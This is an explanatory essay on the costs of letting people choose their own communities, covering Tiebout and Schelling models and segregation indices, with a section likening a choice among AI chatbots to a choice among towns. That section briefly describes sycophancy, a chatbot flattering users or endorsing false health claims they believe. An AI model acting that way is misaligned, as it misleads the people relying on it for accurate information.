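# Sorting, Segregation and Fragmentation as Costs of Letting People Choose Their Own Communities and AI Systems

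## Choosing a community instead of agreeing on common rules

Exit-based pluralism handles disagreement about how to live by letting people choose among communities or services with different rules, instead of settling on one set of rules for everybody. It relies on exit, which means leaving a community, institution or service. The alternative is voice, which means trying to change it from within by complaint, argument or vote. The economist Albert Hirschman compared the two in a 1970 book. According to Tufts University's summary page, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, exit can itself improve a group because departures signal that something is wrong, while voice often takes more effort and causes the speaker more stress. It is a sign of oppression, according to the same page, when people can neither leave nor speak up.

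The appeal of exit is that people who would be outvoted in one community can move to another whose rules they prefer. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want shops to be allowed to open on Sundays and 40 want them shut. A majority vote leaves 40 people under a rule they oppose, and no single rule would leave fewer. If those 40 move to a town of their own, each town can adopt the rule that all its residents want.

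Adding a second town does not by itself reduce the number of dissatisfied people. Two towns of 50, each with 30 supporters of Sunday opening and 20 opponents, would both open the shops and leave 20 people dissatisfied in each, which makes 40 again. If the 20 opponents in the first town and the 30 supporters in the second switch towns, those 50 moves bring the number to zero. They also leave everyone without a neighbor who disagrees about Sundays, and much of the argument over exit-based pluralism is about that side effect.

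The example is also easy because it has only one rule. If people disagree about ten unrelated yes-or-no rules, there are 1,024 possible combinations, far more than there are people in the example. In practice, people have to accept a town that suits them on most rules but not all.

### Where the idea comes from

The standard version of this idea comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), which addresses a problem with public goods, such as parks and policing, that people in a place share. To supply the right amount, a government has to know how much its citizens value these goods, but a rational citizen will understate this, hoping to enjoy the park and avoid the tax. Tiebout argued that at the local level, people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. For example, a family with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and someone else picks one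 with a municipal golf course. Tiebout compared the move to a shopping trip, with local taxes as the prices.

Tiebout's model needs strong assumptions. Households move freely and know what every town offers, there are many towns, and jobs don't restrict where people live because everyone lives on dividends. One town's services neither help nor harm other towns. Each bundle of services also has a population at which it costs least per resident, and towns try to attract or discourage residents to reach it. A beach town whose residents want 500 yards of sand for 13,000 people cannot double in size if it has only 600 yards. Tiebout noted that without a limit like this, the model reduces to the trite solution of making each person a separate municipal government.

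Tiebout knew that real people are neither fully mobile nor fully informed, and he treated the cost of moving as the cost of registering a demand. His theory also included choosing one's neighbors and shutting others out from the start, which bears on the later criticism. He observes in a footnote that people also want to live among "nice" people, and that having more communities would serve this wish too. He also says that a town at its best size can use zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors" to keep newcomers from pushing it past that size.

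James Buchanan, also an economist, arrived at the idea of exit by considering how hard it is to reach agreement. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which he wrote with Tullock, begins with unanimous consent. Its chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* argues that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person would always favor unanimity, since it minimizes the harm to be expected from other people's decisions. But when a plan needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for a bigger share of the gains, and the haggling grows with the group. A lower threshold, such as 80 percent, weakens the holdouts because the others can proceed without them, but then a minority has to live with decisions it opposed.

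Having several towns eases both problems, because a bad decision can cost a resident no more than moving away would. If an opponent of Sunday opening would pay $5,000 to avoid it but can move for $2,000, losing the vote costs them at most $2,000. It also isn't worth their spending more than $2,000 of time and effort on persuading the neighbors.

Buchanan thought this protection was incomplete. In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan describe free migration as a substitute for constitutional limits on taxation, similar in effect to voting rules that require near-unanimity. The substitute is weaker where people have a special reason to stay, so a government with sunny beaches or oil can overcharge its residents to some extent before they leave. In *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (1996), Buchanan argued that people have no exit from politics unless a federal constitution provides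 one, and that a few people ready to leave protect the many who never would. He added that small units tend to be more homogeneous, which his critics consider a drawback but he considered an advantage, because a person feels less threatened among similar people.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its most ambitious form in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them, and asked readers to imagine Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Ayn Rand sharing one. His utopia is a framework in which anyone may found, join or leave a community, and no one may impose a community on others. He also saw it as a method of discovery, because nobody can design the best society by reasoning alone. People try out many communities and abandon those they find defective. These communities can be strict. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework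 for Utopia* (2023), a summary of the argument, mentions the Amish, who live without electricity, and the kibbutz, a communal settlement.

Nozick tends to assume that people will seek out others like themselves, so communities will differ from one another but each will be uniform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls this assumption puzzling and unnecessary, and nothing in Nozick's framework requires it. Someone may choose a city because it is mixed. The two-town example produces uniform towns only because its residents care about just one thing.

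### The charges against it

The most familiar complaint is that free choice makes communities homogeneous. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who calls choosing by leaving "foot voting" and wants much more of it, reports on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that critics of his book raised this objection as often as any other. They feared that foot voting would worsen what the journalist Bill Bishop calls the "Big Sort", the supposed tendency of Americans to cluster with people who share their politics.

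Homogeneity alone is hardly a harm. Buchanan welcomed it, and few people object to a monastery because everyone in it is religious. The complaint becomes serious when combined with either of two other complaints.

Letting people choose their own communities can produce concentrated disadvantage, where poverty, joblessness and weak institutions gather in the same neighborhoods. Moving takes money, and people who leave stop paying for local services. Suppose 100 households pay $1,000 each for a school that costs $100,000 to run. If the 40 richest leave, the remaining 60 must pay about $1,667 each or accept a worse school. They may also lose the parents who complained most effectively because, as Hirschman argued, those who care most about quality may leave first.

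The other is the loss of common deliberation. The 40 opponents of Sunday opening no longer have to answer the 60, or hear them out. That matters little for shop hours, but it matters more when the two towns share a river or vote in the same national election, and have to decide something together after years of not arguing. Somin (2024) points out that Americans can choose among some 89,000 local governments, but concedes that foot voting cannot end all conflict, partly because people care about policies in places where they do not live.

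### Sorting, segregation, polarization and fragmentation

Writers on these criticisms often use four words interchangeably. Sorting is the process by which similar people come to share a place, network or service, whether or not they intend to. Segregation is a state in which groups are unevenly spread across places, networks or services. Polarization is growing distance between groups in their opinions or, in the case of affective polarization, in their feelings toward each other. Fragmentation is the division of one public or one government into several.

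The two towns show that segregation, polarization and fragmentation can occur separately. When the 60 and the 40 separate, segregation becomes complete, but polarization need not rise, because nobody has changed an opinion. Polarization can rise without segregation if the two camps in the original mixed town come to detest each other but nobody moves. Splitting that town down the middle and giving each half its own council fragments its government but leaves both halves as mixed as before. Segregation can also exist without fragmentation, as when two sharply segregated neighborhoods share a single council.

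Sorting and segregation are the hardest pair to separate, because one so often leads to the other. Martin and Webster separated them in *Does Residential Sorting Explain Geographic Polarization* by simulating Americans moving house. "Geographic polarization" in the title means partisan segregation, the uneven spread of party supporters. They found that movers' preference for politically congenial places would have to be roughly five times stronger than it is to maintain the present level of segregation by itself. Moving on its own made places more politically mixed. So even when people lean toward their own side in choosing where to move, and there is a good deal of segregation, that leaning may not account for most of it.

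### How a place becomes homogeneous

That result points to a difficulty in blaming homogeneity on exit. A visitor to the town with closed shops can count 40 people who agree, but can't tell from the count how they came to be there. There are at least four possibilities.

- **They chose it.** Each of them could have lived elsewhere and preferred the closed shops, or the company.
- **Prices kept them out of other places.** They wanted to live in the other town and could not afford it.
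- **Law or discrimination kept them out.** They had the money, but a statute, a landlord or an estate agent stood in the way.
- **They changed while staying put.** Residents came round to their neighbors' view, or children grew up with different politics from their parents', and nobody moved.

Sorting is strictly a cost of free exit only when it results from people freely choosing their town. People shut out by prices or discrimination have too little exit and would benefit from more. Somin makes this argument about exclusionary zoning, the local rules that make new housing hard to build. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls it the biggest obstacle to foot voting because it keeps poorer people out of places with opportunity and often leaves them stuck in failing ones. Exit also plays no part when residents change their minds without moving.

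The strict sense does not settle the matter, though, because one household's free choice affects another's. When well-off families all pick the same suburb, they bid up its rents and exclude poorer families, even if nobody intends to. A community free to write its own rules may also write rules about who can come in. Brennan and Buchanan noted that members of a favored place may not want open entry, even if they would like the right to leave. A defender of exit can fairly refuse blame for a discriminatory law, but less easily for zoning that a town adopted to stay the way its residents chose it.

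### From towns to AI systems

Somin, in *How Foot Voting Enhances Political Freedom*, also counts choices in the private sector as foot voting, and choosing a chatbot fits that description because these systems reflect values. A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. Its developer then usually trains it on human feedback. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the second program scores highly. If the raters favor a certain way of talking about taxes or religion, the chatbot becomes more likely to talk that way. Developers and users can also give the system standing instructions, and many systems keep a memory of earlier conversations. These allow personalization,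 which means adapting answers to what the system has recorded or inferred about the user, such as leaving meat out of a vegetarian's recipes. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, as when a chatbot endorses a false health claim because the user believes it. Feedback training can encourage sycophancy, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

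A single AI system trained on everyone's feedback is like the single town. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that such training mostly aims at average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences between groups. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) goes further and calls the result of using one model for everyone a "Tyranny of the Majority", which is also the complaint of the 40. One remedy is a system that each user can steer toward their own values. Another is a choice among several systems with different values, which is like building the second town.

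Choosing an AI system is only partly like choosing a town. Switching chatbots takes minutes, and a person can use two at once, which is hard to do with towns. In Tiebout's model, towns also keep their services more or less fixed while people move among them, whereas an AI system can change in response to its users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this might happen. Separate systems might become more different as each learns from its own users, or one shared system might learn to give different answers to different people. In the second case, people would get different answers without having to switch systems.

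*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that fitting a system to each user could narrow the information they receive and reinforce what they already think. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that, on questions of value, a system should not erase a disagreement by mirroring the user's view. Both concerns resemble the charge that residents of like-minded towns stop hearing people who disagree with them. Would people who choose AI systems tuned to their own values also stop sharing facts and deliberating together?

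## Formal models of how separate choices add up to segregation

In the two-town example, complete separation gave everyone the rule they wanted. But separate choices can also produce far more segregation than anyone wants, because households choose only their own addresses, not the pattern of the whole city. Researchers study this with formal models in which people follow a few rules of behavior, and work out what pattern those rules produce.

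### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known of these models comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he worked it out by hand and invited readers to repeat it with pennies and nickels, each coin standing for a person.

1. Draw a grid of 13 rows and 16 columns, which makes 208 squares. Scatter 138 coins over it at random, about half of each kind, and leave the other 70 squares empty.
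2. Count the squares touching a coin, usually eight, as its neighborhood. A person is content if at least half of their neighbors are of their own kind.
3. Move a discontented person to the nearest empty square where they would be content.
4. Check the neighbors again, since every move changes the mix at both ends and can make contented people discontented. Continue until nobody wants to move.

In Schelling's starting layout, 43 of the 138 people were discontented, and about half of the average person's neighbors were of their own kind. By the time people stopped moving, that share had risen to just over 80 percent, and the number of people with no neighbor of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved people in a different order from the same start, they separated even more.

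Nobody had asked for segregation. Each person wanted only half of their neighbors to be of their own kind, and a regular alternating pattern would have given them that. But when someone moves, the people of their own kind who lived near them lose a like neighbor, and people of the other kind near their new home gain an unlike one, so one move can set off several more.

The result depends heavily on how many similar neighbors people demand. When people wanted about a third of their neighbors to be like them, similar neighbors outnumbered different ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When they wanted half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. A higher demand makes more people discontented at the start and sends each mover to a place with more of their own kind.

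Segregation can arise even when nobody objects to the other group. In another version of the model, everyone wanted three neighbors of their own kind out of eight and didn't care who lived in the other five squares. Just over 75 percent of people's neighbors still ended up being of their own kind, nearly the same result as when people avoided the other group.

### A neighborhood with a boundary

Schelling's bounded-neighborhood model has one area with a fixed edge, and everyone in it reacts to the same overall ratio of the two groups, whereas on the checkerboard everyone has a slightly different neighborhood. The model fits a school or a club as well as a district. Everybody would like to live in the area, but they stay out or leave if the other group is too large compared with their own.

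Suppose 100 white people and 50 Black people might live in the neighborhood. The most tolerant white person accepts up to two Black residents for every white one, the least tolerant accepts none, and the rest fall on a straight line in between. Black people's tolerance of white residents follows the same line. In both groups, the most tolerant people arrive first and leave last.

If W white people live in the area, the least tolerant of them accepts up to 2 × (1 − W/100) Black residents per white resident. Multiplying by W gives the largest number of Black residents that all of them accept, 2W × (1 − W/100). Similarly, B Black residents all accept up to 2B × (1 − B/50) white residents.

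A mixed neighborhood is possible. With 25 white and 25 Black residents, the white residents accept up to 37 Black neighbors and the Black residents accept up to 25 white neighbors, so all 50 are content.

The mix doesn't last, because it also suits people who are still outside. The 26th white person accepts up to 1.48 Black residents per white resident and would find slightly fewer than one, so they move in. But a group of Black residents, whatever its size, will all accept at most 25 white residents. A group of 10 accepts up to 16, a group of 25 accepts up to 25, and a group of 40 accepts only 16, because a larger group includes less tolerant people. The least tolerant Black resident leaves, which worsens the ratio for the remaining 24, and another leaves. This continues until no Black residents are left and all 100 white people have moved in.

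That outcome is stable because even the most tolerant Black person accepts only two white residents per Black one, and would face 100 white residents on moving in. An area with all 50 Black people and no white people is also stable, and the process can lead to it if Black residents start with a large enough majority.

Everyone living in the 25-25 neighborhood was content to stay, so it was free entry that broke it up. If a rule admitted at most 20 people from each group, the mix would survive, because 20 white residents would accept up to 32 Black ones, 20 Black residents would accept up to 24 white ones, and nobody else could enter and upset the balance. This is awkward for exit-based pluralism, because people who want a mixed community may have to restrict the right to join it.

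More tolerance can help too. With 100 white and 100 Black people, and the most tolerant in each group willing to be outnumbered five to one, Schelling found a stable mix of 80 from each group. With the same tolerance but twice as many white people as Black people, the mix wasn't stable because too many tolerant white people moved in. Making the less tolerant white people even less tolerant could make it stable by keeping them away.

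Online services usually have no limit on the number of users. Lynham and Neary (2021), in *Tiebout Meets Schelling Online*, modeled two groups choosing between two platforms with unlimited room and free switching. People in each group liked sharing a platform with their own group and disliked sharing it with the other. Whether a mixed platform tipped into segregation depended on both the number of people from each group on each platform and the ratio between them.

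### The dispute over how robust the result is

The people represented by Schelling's coins tolerated an even mix but did not especially prefer one. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, assumed that everyone preferred one. He had noticed that 55 percent of Black respondents in a 1982 American survey preferred a half-Black, half-white neighborhood, while only about 3 percent of Black residents of metropolitan Chicago lived in one in 1990.

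In one of Zhang's simulations, everyone likes an even mix of neighbors best but would rather be in the majority than in the minority. A person with eight neighbors scores 1 if four share their color, 0.6 if all eight do, and 0 if none do. Pairs of people get the chance to swap homes, and usually do if the swap raises their combined score.

Suppose a white person and a Black person each have two neighbors of their own color and six of the other, a mix that scores 0.5. If they swap homes, each has six neighbors of their own color and scores 0.8. Both gain, but both neighborhoods become less mixed, and the neighbors have no say in the swap.

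Swaps in the other direction rarely happen. A white person with seven white neighbors would gain 0.2 by moving to a home with five, but the Black person living there would go from three Black neighbors to one and lose 0.5.

Zhang started the simulation from a perfect checkerboard, where everyone had the highest possible score, and the city still drifted to almost complete separation. It ended up there however strongly people liked an even mix, as long as they preferred being in the majority to being in the minority. *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2011) shows that complete segregation persists because it is the pattern least likely to tip into another.

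The sociologists Bruch and Mare doubted that people judge neighborhoods by a threshold, as Schelling's model assumes. Under his rule, a neighborhood with 45 percent of a person's own group is as bad as one with 25 percent, but one with 50 percent is acceptable. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), they simulated a city of 250,000 homes in which each additional neighbor of a person's own group made a place a little more attractive. Segregation almost vanished, and the dissimilarity index settled at about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the share of either group that would have to move for both to be evenly spread.

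Bruch and Mare's explanation was that people sometimes move against their preferences. If others respond to small changes in a neighborhood's makeup, a few such moves make the neighborhood slightly more attractive to members of the movers' group, who follow. A few arrivals don't have this effect when people respond only once their group's share reaches a threshold.

van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce this result. In both teams' simulations, the chance of choosing a home with smooth preferences is proportional to e^(βx), where x is the share of neighbors from one's own group and β is the weight of that preference relative to luck. Take someone choosing between an area with 90 percent of their own group and one with 10 percent. If β is 1, they pick the 90 percent area about 69 percent of the time; if β is 5, they do so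 about 98 percent of the time. Bruch and Mare had published results for a β of 1 and reported that higher values made little difference. When van de Rijt and colleagues raised β above 3, smooth preferences also produced high segregation.

Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, conceded that their code contained an error and that realistic preferences, taken from a Detroit survey, can produce high segregation. They maintained the narrower claim that the shape of preferences still matters. If both groups had the preferences of Detroit's Black respondents, the dissimilarity index would be only about 0.1. At least 85 percent of those respondents would be willing to live in neighborhoods ranging from 29 to 86 percent white, so a few moves in or out would drive few people away.

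On this point the two teams' simulations largely agree. Van de Rijt and colleagues also found that people who wanted diversity stayed mixed if they regarded a broad range of mixes as equally good, and separated if they cared strongly about every small departure from half and half. Schelling's result therefore still holds after the dispute, except that mixed places can last when most people are relaxed about the exact mix.

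### Separation by income

The same kind of process can separate people by income even if nobody cares about a neighbor's race. The economist Roland Bénabou built models in which neighbors matter because they affect children's prospects. In his *Workings of a City*, as summarized in Ponzetto's *Urban Economics* (2012), it is easier to acquire a high level of skill where more neighbors do so.

If better-off families are willing to pay more for such neighbors than poorer families are, they outbid the poorer families and gather in the same places. Each family considers what its own children gain from moving, but not what the children who stay behind lose.

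A small example shows when segregation wastes money. Ten well-off and ten poor families, each with one child, live in two neighborhoods of ten homes each. Each child's later yearly earnings depend on the neighbors.

| Child's family | All-poor neighborhood | Evenly mixed | All-well-off neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off | $48,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| Poor | $30,000 | $40,000 | $42,000 |

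Living in the all-well-off neighborhood rather than the all-poor one raises a well-off child's earnings by $17,000 a year and a poor child's by $12,000, so well-off families outbid poor families to live there. If both neighborhoods were mixed, the 20 children would together earn $1,000,000 a year. After separation they earn $950,000, because each well-off child gains $5,000 and each poor child loses $10,000.

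The poor families could in principle pay the well-off to stay, since the poor lose more from separation than the well-off gain. But each poor family would benefit from the mix whether or not it contributed, so the money would be hard to collect.

If well-off children instead earn $75,000 in the all-well-off neighborhood, separation raises the total to $1,050,000, although the poor children still lose $10,000 each. With equal numbers of families, separation raises the total if the well-off gain more than the poor lose and lowers it if they gain less. The gap between the two groups widens in both cases.

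Bénabou thought waste was the more likely outcome. *Equity and Efficiency in Human Capital Investment* (Bénabou, 1996) found that minor differences in wealth, preferences or access to credit can produce marked separation, and that separation tends to go too far. In *Workings of a City*, separation can push whole communities out of the labor force. Where high-skill workers can isolate themselves completely, production collapses, which makes their attempt to escape their neighbors self-defeating.

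In *Heterogeneity, Stratification, and Growth*, Bénabou found that mixing may slow growth at first and raise output later, depending on how much people's skills complement one another locally and across the economy. His earlier paper, *Education, Income Distribution and Growth* (1994), adds that separation reinforces itself, so it is probably much harder to reverse than to stop early. Equalizing school budgets may not be enough if families remain as separated as before, because achievement could fall more in rich communities than it rises in poor ones.

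### Who leaves first

Families who leave also stop complaining. Hirschman made this argument in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* by comparing a rise in price with a fall in quality. When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth the old price, but when quality falls, the first to leave may be those who valued it most. These customers, who would also have complained hardest, mind the decline most and will pay for something better.

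Suppose 50 of a school's 100 families care enough to complain about bad teaching, and the head will act once 30 complain. If no other school is available, all 50 complain and the teaching improves. If the 30 families who care most move their children elsewhere, only 20 complainers remain, and the teaching doesn't improve for the 70 families who stay.

Hirschman's own example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. The customers with the most reason to complain had switched to trucks, and the managers had little to fear from losing them because public money covered the railway's losses.

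The option to exit can strengthen voice when departures would hurt the institution. If the school's budget depends on enrollment, and the 30 families warn the head that they will leave at the end of the year, their complaint carries more weight than if they had nowhere to go. But they have to stay long enough to complain. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps them there, because people who are attached to a place try to improve it before they give up on it.

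In a 1993 essay, Hirschman described both effects in East Germany. For decades, departures to the West had thinned the opposition. In 1989, the sudden flight of thousands of people helped prompt those who remained to protest in the streets.

This limits Buchanan's claim that a few people ready to leave protect the many who never would. They protect the others if the government loses something when they go. A town government that is glad to be rid of its critics, or that gets its money from elsewhere, can let them leave without changing anything.

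### From mechanism to size

These models give reasons to expect a cost, but estimating its size requires putting measured quantities into them. The economist Michael Kremer did this for inequality in *How Much Does Sorting Increase Inequality?* (1997). In his model, a child's years of schooling depend on the parents' average schooling (with a weight of roughly 0.4), the average schooling of adults in the neighborhood (roughly 0.15), and chance.

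Kremer calculated that doubling the correlation between neighbors' schooling would raise the long-run standard deviation of schooling by only 1.7 percent, and ending neighborhood sorting by education would lower it by 1.6 percent. The effects are small because living in a neighborhood where adults have two more years of schooling than average adds only about 0.3 years to a child's schooling, and the child passes on only part of that gain.

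The main objection is that Kremer's equation is linear. An additional year of neighbors' schooling adds the same amount for every child, so rearranging families moves gains from some children to others without changing the average. By contrast, the poor children in the table above gain $10,000 from the step up to a mixed neighborhood but only $2,000 from the next step.

In *Sorting and Long-Run Inequality* (2001), Fernández and Rogerson used a nonlinear model in which additional parental schooling has diminishing benefits for children, less-educated parents have more children, and wages depend on how scarce skilled workers are. They found that more sorting would significantly raise income inequality. Their result casts doubt on Kremer's small estimate for neighborhoods, but it doesn't provide a better one because they studied sorting in marriage.

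Schelling's models give even less guidance about size. He left out organized discrimination and separation by income, and granted that both might deserve more attention than the individual choices he studied. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but thinks it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. His view is compatible with Schelling's results, which show that mild preferences can be enough to divide a city, but not whether they divided any particular one.

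Only observation can settle whether this happens in practice, and economists have since searched census records for tipping points in American cities. Similarly, simulations of AI users and the systems that learn from them can show how such systems might diverge, but not how far real ones have.

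## How segregation and ideological isolation are measured

To check such models against real places, researchers need a numerical measure of how separated two groups are. They use several, which can give conflicting results for the same city. For example, a city might have 100 members of group A and 100 of group B, living in four neighborhoods of 50 people each.

| Neighborhood | Members of A | Members of B | Share belonging to A |
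|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Fourth | 10 | 40 | 20% |

### Dissimilarity, exposure and isolation

The dissimilarity index compares each neighborhood's share of all the A's with its share of all the B's:

D = ½ × Σ |aⱼ/A − bⱼ/B|

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the numbers of each group in neighborhood j, A and B are the city totals, and Σ means adding up the result for every neighborhood. The first neighborhood has 40 percent of the A's and 10 percent of the B's, a gap of 0.3. The four gaps are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and half their sum is 0.4.

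To make every neighborhood half A and half B, 40 of the 100 A's would have to move, 30 from the first neighborhood to the fourth and 10 from the second to the third. If people traded homes instead, 20 A's and 20 B's would have to move. Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025) describe the index in this second way in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, as the sum of the shares of each group that would have to move.

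Exposure is about whom people meet. It is the average share of a group in the neighborhoods where people live:

A's exposure to A = Σ (aⱼ/A) × (aⱼ/nⱼ)

B's exposure to A = Σ (bⱼ/B) × (aⱼ/nⱼ)

The isolation index is group A's share of the population in the average A member's neighborhood, minus its share in the average B member's neighborhood. If those shares are 60 and 40 percent, the index is 0.2. It is 0 when the two shares are equal and 1 when no neighborhood contains both groups.

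An isolation index of 0.2 also means that encounters between the groups are a fifth less common than they would be if the groups were evenly spread, an equivalence that Gentzkow and Shapiro set out in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010). If everyone in the example met random residents of their own neighborhood, 40 percent of encounters would be between an A and a B, compared with 50 percent under an even spread.

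Unlike dissimilarity, exposure depends on the size of the groups. If half the B's in every neighborhood left the city, dissimilarity would stay at 0.4, but A's exposure to its own group would rise from 0.6 to about 0.73 because there would be fewer B's to meet. Theil's information index, which compares the diversity of each neighborhood with that of the whole city, has the added ability to handle more than two groups and to split total segregation into segregation between districts and within them.

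### Why boundaries and scale matter

Suppose the city merges the first neighborhood with the fourth and the second with the third. Each new neighborhood has 50 A's and 50 B's, so dissimilarity and isolation both fall to zero, although nobody has moved or met anyone new. If the city instead merges the first with the second and the third with the fourth, dissimilarity stays at 0.4 and isolation falls only to 0.16.

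A low segregation figure for large areas can hide much separation inside them. Conversely, a state can lean heavily toward one party while supporters of both live side by side. Brown and colleagues point out that such a state's lean affects elections but raises less concern about local separation. They therefore calculate partisan segregation at several levels, from congressional districts down to census blocks with a few dozen residents. For neighborhoods they mostly use census tracts, which generally have between 1,200 and 8,000 people.

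Using smaller areas can make measurements less accurate, especially when the data come from a survey. In a city where every area is half group A and half group B, a survey might reach only two people per area. If the researcher counts people as their own neighbors, the average A appears to live in an area that is 75 percent A, and the average B in one that is 25 percent A. The isolation index is then 0.5, when the true value is 0. Leaving each person out of their own count removes the error. In American survey data on conservatives and liberals, this correction cut the isolation index for ZIP codes from 0.416 to 0.094, according to Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Online Appendix* (2011).

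### Starting from each voter

One way to avoid arbitrary boundaries is to define a separate neighborhood for each person. *Supplemental Information for The Measurement of Partisan Sorting for 180 Million Voters* describes how Brown and Enos did this in a 2021 study of registered voters in the United States. They found the 1,000 registered voters living nearest to each voter and calculated what share belonged to each party. Closer neighbors counted for more, so someone 50 meters away had twice the weight of someone 100 meters away. A trial with 10,000 voters and up to 50,000 neighbors each had suggested that going beyond 1,000 added little.

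Guerin's *Democrats and Republicans Live Segregated Even within Neighborhoods, Harvard Researchers Find* reports that, for both the median Democrat and the median Republican, about three in ten encounters near home would be with someone from the other party. If the parties were evenly spread across the country, about 43 percent of a Democrat's neighbors would be Republicans and about 51 percent of a Republican's would be Democrats. One Democrat in ten had virtually no exposure to Republicans. Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021) attributes "almost zero interactions" to the typical Democrat, but that describes this most isolated tenth.

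The method of counting neighbors changes the result a good deal, as Brown and Enos's alternative calculations show.

| Method of counting neighbors | Republicans around the median Democrat | Democrats around the median Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the ZIP code | 37% | 42% |
| Everyone in the census tract | 35% | 39% |
| 1,000 nearest, weighted by order of closeness | 31% | 36% |
| 1,000 nearest, weighted by the inverse square of distance | 13% | 21% |

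The last row is so low because almost all the weight falls on the nearest neighbor, who is often a spouse or relative. When Brown and Enos left out people at the same address, the gap between Democrats and Republicans from the same place shrank but persisted, even within census tracts. Measures based on fixed areas understated isolation on average but overstated it for many voters.

Party membership is the weak point, since about 60 percent of the voters on file were not registered with a major party. Brown and Enos first used the party primary these people had last voted in, then estimated the rest from age, race, gender, turnout and local election results. They tested the estimates against a survey and found an average squared error of about 0.23, which they interpret as roughly 77 percent accuracy. That interpretation is generous, because giving everybody a 50 percent chance would produce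 an error of 0.25. However, errors about individuals partly cancel out over 1,000 neighbors, and the county averages correlate at 0.92 with past presidential votes. Some of that correlation is expected, because the 2016 vote was used to make the estimates.

### Whom people meet during the day

Residential measures of segregation leave out the people someone meets outside their neighborhood. Athey, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating experienced racial segregation in US cities using large-scale GPS data*, tracked more than 17 million smartphones during the first four months of 2017. They divided American metropolitan areas into squares about 500 feet wide and calculated the isolation index from the squares people visited instead of the tract they lived in. Average isolation was 0.46, compared with 0.61 for the residential measure. It was lowest in shops, restaurants and places of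 entertainment, and somewhat higher in churches and schools.

The two measures rank cities similarly, with a correlation of 0.86, so residential figures are a good guide to which cities are more segregated than others, but a poorer guide to how much contact there is. But the phone data did not include anyone's race, so Athey and colleagues sorted phones by whether the home square was mostly white. The data also could not be used to distinguish talking to someone from being in the same place, so a diner counts as equally exposed to the cook and to the friend across the table.

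*Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities* (Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues, 2023) measures segregation by wealth, with the rent or estimated rental value of a person's home standing in for wealth. An encounter was counted when two phones were recorded within 50 meters and five minutes of each other, which gave 1.6 billion encounters among 9.6 million people. The measure is the correlation between a person's own wealth and the average wealth of the people they encounter. It was 38 percent lower than the equivalent figure for home tracts, largely because only 2.4 percent of encounters took place with both people in their home tract.

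Nilforoshan and colleagues found that the ten largest metropolitan areas were 67 percent more segregated than those with fewer than 100,000 people. They attribute the difference to choice. The average resident of a very large metropolitan area has 22 times as many restaurants within ten kilometers, and these restaurants differ more in the wealth of their customers. In a small town, rich and poor are more likely to eat at the same place because there are few others. Choosing among restaurants in a large city is a form of sorting by exit that doesn't require moving house. Cities where shopping centers lay between rich and poor neighborhoods were less segregated, although a comparison between cities cannot prove that building one there would bring people together.

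Repeated contact was also more segregated than chance contact. The median correlation was 0.57 among pairs who crossed paths at least five times, and 0.17 at stadiums. If people come to understand each other through sustained contact, the lower daytime figures are less reassuring than they look.

Other researchers have applied the same approach at a finer scale and to politics. Moro, Calacci and colleagues (2021), in *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities*, found that places close together can differ greatly in how mixed their visitors' incomes are. *Human mobility patterns are associated with experienced partisan segregation* uses phone data to estimate how unevenly a place's visitors are split between parties.

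### News, neighbors and friends on one scale

The isolation index can be calculated for any two groups and any set of places, and the places can be newspapers or websites. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used it to compare news with face-to-face contact. For each news outlet, they calculated the share of conservatives among users who called themselves either conservative or liberal. In 2009, the average conservative got online news from sites whose audience was 60.6 percent conservative, and the average liberal from sites whose audience was 53.1 percent conservative. The difference of 7.5 percentage points gives an isolation index of 0.075, roughly the difference between someone who gets all their news from USA Today's site and someone who gets it all from CNN's.

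The figures from the *Online Appendix* run from television news to the people with whom Americans discuss politics.

| Where people get news or meet | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 0.018 |
| Cable television news | 0.033 |
| Magazines | 0.047 |
| Local newspapers | 0.048 |
| Online news | 0.075 |
| ZIP code | 0.094 |
| National newspapers | 0.104 |
| Voluntary associations | 0.145 |
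| Work | 0.168 |
| Neighborhood | 0.187 |
| Family | 0.243 |
| People they trust | 0.303 |
| Political discussion partners | 0.394 |

People were most isolated from the other side in relationships where they talked about politics, and least isolated when they watched the evening news. The broad pattern is secure, but some neighboring rows are too close to rank. For example, the standard error for neighborhoods is 0.056, so neighborhoods and workplaces may not really differ.

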